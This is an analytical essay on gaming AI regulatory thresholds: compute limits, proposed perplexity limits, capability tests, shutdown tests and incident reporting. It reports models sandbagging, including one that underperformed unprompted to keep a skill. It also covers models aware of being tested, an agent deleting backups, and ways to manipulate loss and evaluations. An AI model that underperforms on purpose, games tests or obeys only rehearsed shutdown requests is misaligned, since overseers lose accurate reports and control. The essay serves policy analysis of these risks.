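The compute threshold in California's SB 53 is now failing in the second way. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single training run. The cause is better algorithms, and nothing suggests that Anthropic kept its models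 small to avoid the law. Since June, the company has asked for the threshold to be lowered to 10²⁵. Legislators can correct drift by updating the proxy, but a company that is manipulating the proxy will adapt to the update as well.

### Looking less capable

Sandbagging means making a model look weaker than it is, and either a company or the model itself can do it. In 2024, researchers used only instructions to get leading models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while still answering harmless ones well. Also in 2024, Apollo Research let models read that they would lose their arithmetic skill if they scored above 50% on an arithmetic test. Nobody asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to underperform, but it scored 34%, compared with 99% when it had a reason to do well.

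Testers can sometimes undo sandbagging by training the model further. When researchers taught models to hide an ability unless the user typed a password, training on a few good worked examples was often enough to bring it back. But this requires permission to train the model, which outside testers rarely get.

A company can also get a low score by not trying hard to draw out what the model can do. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task on 10% of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will record 10%, while an attacker who makes twenty has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Weak testing can be unintentional. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that standard techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, might have slightly improved results on some of its tests.

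Sharp numerical limits encourage companies to build products just below them. After the United States restricted exports of AI chips in October 2022, Nvidia designed versions for China with slower connections between chips, which put them under the limit. The government rewrote the rule a year later to cover them. An AI developer could split a long training run into shorter ones that it counts separately, or train a large model for internal use and a smaller one on its outputs. There is no public evidence that any developer has done either to avoid an AI law.

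A company can also game test scores by retraining. Suppose it must add safeguards if a model answers at least 50 of 100 questions correctly, and its model would answer 52% correctly on average. The model has about a 31% chance of scoring below 50 by luck. If the company trains five equally able versions and submits the one with the lowest score, the chance that it scores below 50 is about 84%. An auditor can prevent this by requiring the results for every version, provided the company discloses them all.

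Finally, a company can change its own threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to announce any such change and to keep stronger protections than the rival. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third safety level so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, about a week before releasing the first model under that level. Competitive pressure makes such changes easy to defend, because a company that keeps its safeguards while rivals drop theirs may lose customers without making anyone safer. But every company can use this argument, and each one that relaxes its rules strengthens the argument for the others.

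Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a threshold to correct it or to evade it. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice in 2026 as its models approached it, which looks suspicious. But it then told investors that it had met the threshold, which a company trying to avoid the threshold would be unlikely to do. It would help if companies applied the old and new versions side by side for a few months and published both results.

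### The dispute over perplexity

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other shared measurements, and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a week later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits, with safeguards before each step up.

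Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose the four tokens that actually come next had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The calculation then runs:

1. Multiply the four probabilities, which gives 1/64.
2. Take the fourth root, because there are four tokens. The typical probability is about 0.35.
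3. Divide 1 by that number. The perplexity is about 2.83, so the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens.
4. Take the natural logarithm, 1.04. This is the log-perplexity, which developers also call the loss.

Better models have lower figures. OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and reported that a model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics (overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026)). If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, where that probability would be about 50%.

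Perplexity has some advantages as a warning sign. Most benchmarks stop being informative once models get nearly everything right, whereas perplexity has kept falling. Developers can also measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve problems and act as an assistant.

On December 4, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the loss that OpenAI had published with each model's score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

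| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that a loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would therefore have stopped very little of OpenAI's progress in that period. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before, but 机器之心 reports that the capability index hasn't sped up to the same extent. Nobody has a stable way to convert between loss and the index.

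Kaplan's second objection is that loss is easy to game. Suppose a developer trains a model with a log-perplexity of 0.76 to give a probability of only one in a million to certain tokens, which make up 1% of the test text. Each of those tokens now adds 13.8 to the total instead of about 0.76. The average rises to 0.89, so the model looks almost as weak as GPT-4, although it predicts the other 99% of the text as well as before. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

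An auditor would notice a missing letter, but other methods are less obvious. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity doesn't always favour the more accurate model, because confident mistakes raise it sharply. For example, a model that chooses correctly between two options 90% of the time, but always gives its choice a probability of 99.9%, has a log-perplexity of 0.69. A model that is right only 80% of the time but gives its choice a probability of 70% scores better, at 0.53. Kaplan's own examples include changing how the size of training adjustments shrinks near the end of a run, and letting the format of the test text drift from that of the training data.

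A company loses very little by using these tricks, because customers don't pay for pretraining loss. To look worse on a general capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. This is Kaplan's best argument, and it applies to other tests too, since a low score is more believable if the company had to sacrifice something it values to get it.

But the argument is weaker for dangerous abilities than for general ones. Few customers want help with pathogens, so a developer could suppress that skill without losing much business. A low score is a success if the developer has removed the skill, but if a user could restore it with a few worked examples, the model has passed the test without becoming much safer.

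Another problem is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model reads a passage as 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.76 per token, for a total of 76. If another model predicts the whole passage equally well but reads it as 130 tokens, its average is only 0.58. Davidmanheim (2026) says in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit than OpenAI's, because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this isn't hard. That seems right, since an auditor could divide the total loss by the number of characters instead.

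The third drawback is how companies would respond to the limit. Kaplan expects them to apply more reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. When Anthropic tested four recent models for misaligned behaviour, scores fell steadily from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most aware of being tested. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning that monitors can't read. The evidence is too limited to show which danger is greater.

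Larsen and colleagues would still support a limit on perplexity if a reasonable third party enforced it. They consider perplexity harder to game than a company's promise to write a viable safety case, and expect auditors to catch the worst abuses by reading the training code and data and by training the model further to reveal hidden abilities. It might still be unclear whether a company that starts training its models to predict several tokens at once is evading the limit or doing ordinary research. They worry more about "overhang", which is when a company discovers better algorithms but doesn't use them while the limit applies. If someone then stole the algorithms or the company broke the limit, capabilities could jump quickly.

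Kaplan is right that a limit on loss alone would be a poor rule, but loss could still help a regulator decide which models need more scrutiny. A low loss is good evidence that a model is at least fairly capable. A high loss shows very little, so it shouldn't excuse any model from scrutiny.

Kaplan would combine a capability index with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures also have weaknesses. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

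### Making an outcome look better

Outcome criteria are at least as easy for companies to game. The simplest way is to claim that a remedy exists. PocketOS had backups, but its agent deleted them along with the database. In 2017, the software company GitLab accidentally deleted live data and then discovered that none of its five backup and replication methods was working properly. GitLab wasn't trying to deceive anyone, so even a sincere claim that backups exist is weak evidence that data can be recovered, and a timed recovery drill is much better evidence.

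A company can also choose the time horizon. It would want a long deadline for repairing damage, so that more damage counts as reversible, and a short period for counting harms. Suppose a rule allows a 2% chance of permanent loss, and an agent carries a 1% chance each year. The agent passes over one year but fails over ten, when the chance is about 9.6%. Climate policy has a similar problem. A tonne of methane counts for roughly 80 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide over 20 years but only about 30 times as much over a century, so the choice of period can change which polluter looks worse.

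Developers can train models to pass shutdown tests. Until regulators exposed it in 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only then. An AI developer could get a similar result without writing such software, because a model trained on the six stop requests in Biyani and colleagues' tests might obey those and ignore a seventh. Regulators want developers to train models to stop, but they also need to know whether the training carries over to real use. Researchers helped to catch Volkswagen by driving its cars on ordinary roads, and the equivalent for an AI agent would be an unannounced shutdown drill on a working system.

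Permanent losses can often be blamed on the user. The Swedish broadcaster that lost a season of television blamed "the human factor", and in most incidents somebody did grant the permission or write the instruction. American road-safety regulators faced a similar problem with Tesla's Autopilot. In 16 crashes they examined in 2022, it had given up control less than a second before impact on average, so under a narrow rule, those crashes might have been attributed to the driver. Their reporting rule avoids this by covering any crash in which such a system was in use during the 30 seconds before impact. A rule for AI agents could likewise cover any permanent loss that an agent's actions contributed to, whoever gave the order, and leave fault to be decided later.

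A company that doesn't look for incidents will have few to report. Under SB 53, for example, a developer doesn't have to report an incident it hasn't discovered. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it searched billions of agent runs, and the search made its record look worse than that of a company that hadn't looked.

Auditors could estimate how many incidents a company misses by planting harmless fake ones. If staff catch 5 of 20 planted incidents, they are probably finding about a quarter of similar real ones, so a company that reports 10 real incidents may have had about 40. The true number would be higher if the real incidents were harder to spot than the planted ones.

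Companies can also keep each incident below a legal threshold, such as SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties from one event. A developer could divide a large deployment among many customers and treat each loss as a separate event, even if one flaw caused them all. Banking law had a similar loophole. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and when people began splitting deposits to stay below that amount, Congress made the splitting a crime. Gomez and colleagues' criteria would also make splitting less useful, because an assessor judges incidents with a shared cause together.

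### Who can check the answer

The tests differ a good deal in how easily an outsider can detect gaming:

| Test | Who holds the evidence | How cheaply someone can check it | What follows if a dangerous system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score | The developer, though others can test a released model | Expert time, and permission to train the model | Weak safeguards, which the developer can strengthen unless the weights are gone |
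| Pretraining loss | The developer | Cheap to calculate, expensive to check for manipulation | The same, and reinforcement learning may add more ability |
| Recovery drill | The firm using the system and its cloud provider | Often a few hours of staff time | The firm discovers the problem when it needs the backup |
| Shutdown test | The developer in the laboratory, the user on real servers | Cheap in the laboratory, disruptive on a working system | An agent may keep running during an emergency |
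| Incident record | Developer, user and victims, each with a part | Expensive, since someone has to search the logs | More harm from a cause that nobody has fixed |
| Forecast of catastrophe | Nobody has direct evidence | No reliable check | Possibly a permanent disaster |

Outcome criteria vary widely in how easy they are to game. A recovery drill is probably the hardest test to fake if an outsider chooses the time and watches, because the outsider can see whether the data is restored. A forecast of catastrophe is the easiest to manipulate, since a company can hire whichever expert has the lowest estimate. Capability tests are in between, because outsiders can repeat them but depend on the developer for access.

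Evaluators who get access may still be unable to publish what they find. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, though METR could disclose that the redactions existed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. This would make most kinds of gaming harder, including manipulation of perplexity, but would do less about harms that occur on customers' machines.

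A capability test can also fail a harmless model, and users then lose some of the model's benefits until the developer adds safeguards or shows that the test was wrong. A failed recovery drill does less harm, because the firm can usually repair its backups, and it needed working backups anyway.

### Requiring both tests, or accepting either

A rule could combine the two kinds of test, imposing extra duties on a system that fails either one, or only on a system that fails both. Suppose that, through gaming or error, a dangerous system passes the capability test 30% of the time and the outcome test 40% of the time. Suppose a safe system wrongly fails the capability test 10% of the time and the outcome test 15% of the time, and that the two tests' results are independent.

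| Duties apply if the system fails | Dangerous systems that escape | Safe systems caught |
|---|---|---|
| The capability test | 30% | 10% |
| The outcome test | 40% | 15% |
| Either test | 12% | 23.5% |
| Both tests | 58% | 1.5% |

A rule that classifies a system as dangerous only if it fails both the capability test and the irreversibility test sounds more rigorous than one that requires failing just one, but it is much easier to avoid. A company can escape it by gaming either test, whereas it would have to game both if failing one were enough.

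Pachocki's proposal belongs in the last row. It would bind a company only if the company's model had crossed the perplexity limit and people's ability to monitor AI hadn't reached the milestone. The company could escape by making the model's loss look worse or by declaring that its monitoring was good enough. Larsen and colleagues note that the proposal doesn't specify who would judge this. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage is also easy to escape because all of its conditions must hold at once. A company could avoid it by describing its systems' access to sensitive assets as less than extensive.

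The 12% in the table is optimistic because the two results are unlikely to be independent. A company willing to manipulate one test would probably manipulate the other, and a model that recognises tests might behave well in both. In the worst case, every system that escapes the capability test also escapes the outcome test, and the figure goes back up to 30%. A regulator can reduce this overlap by getting the evidence from different organisations, for example by having an outside evaluator test the model and the cloud provider run the recovery drill.

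The "either" rule also wrongly flags almost a quarter of safe systems in this example. That error rate would be unacceptable if failing a test led directly to a ban, because companies would have a strong reason to game the tests and could fairly complain about the errors. It is much more reasonable if a failure leads to an outside inspection, which an honest company can pass in a few weeks.
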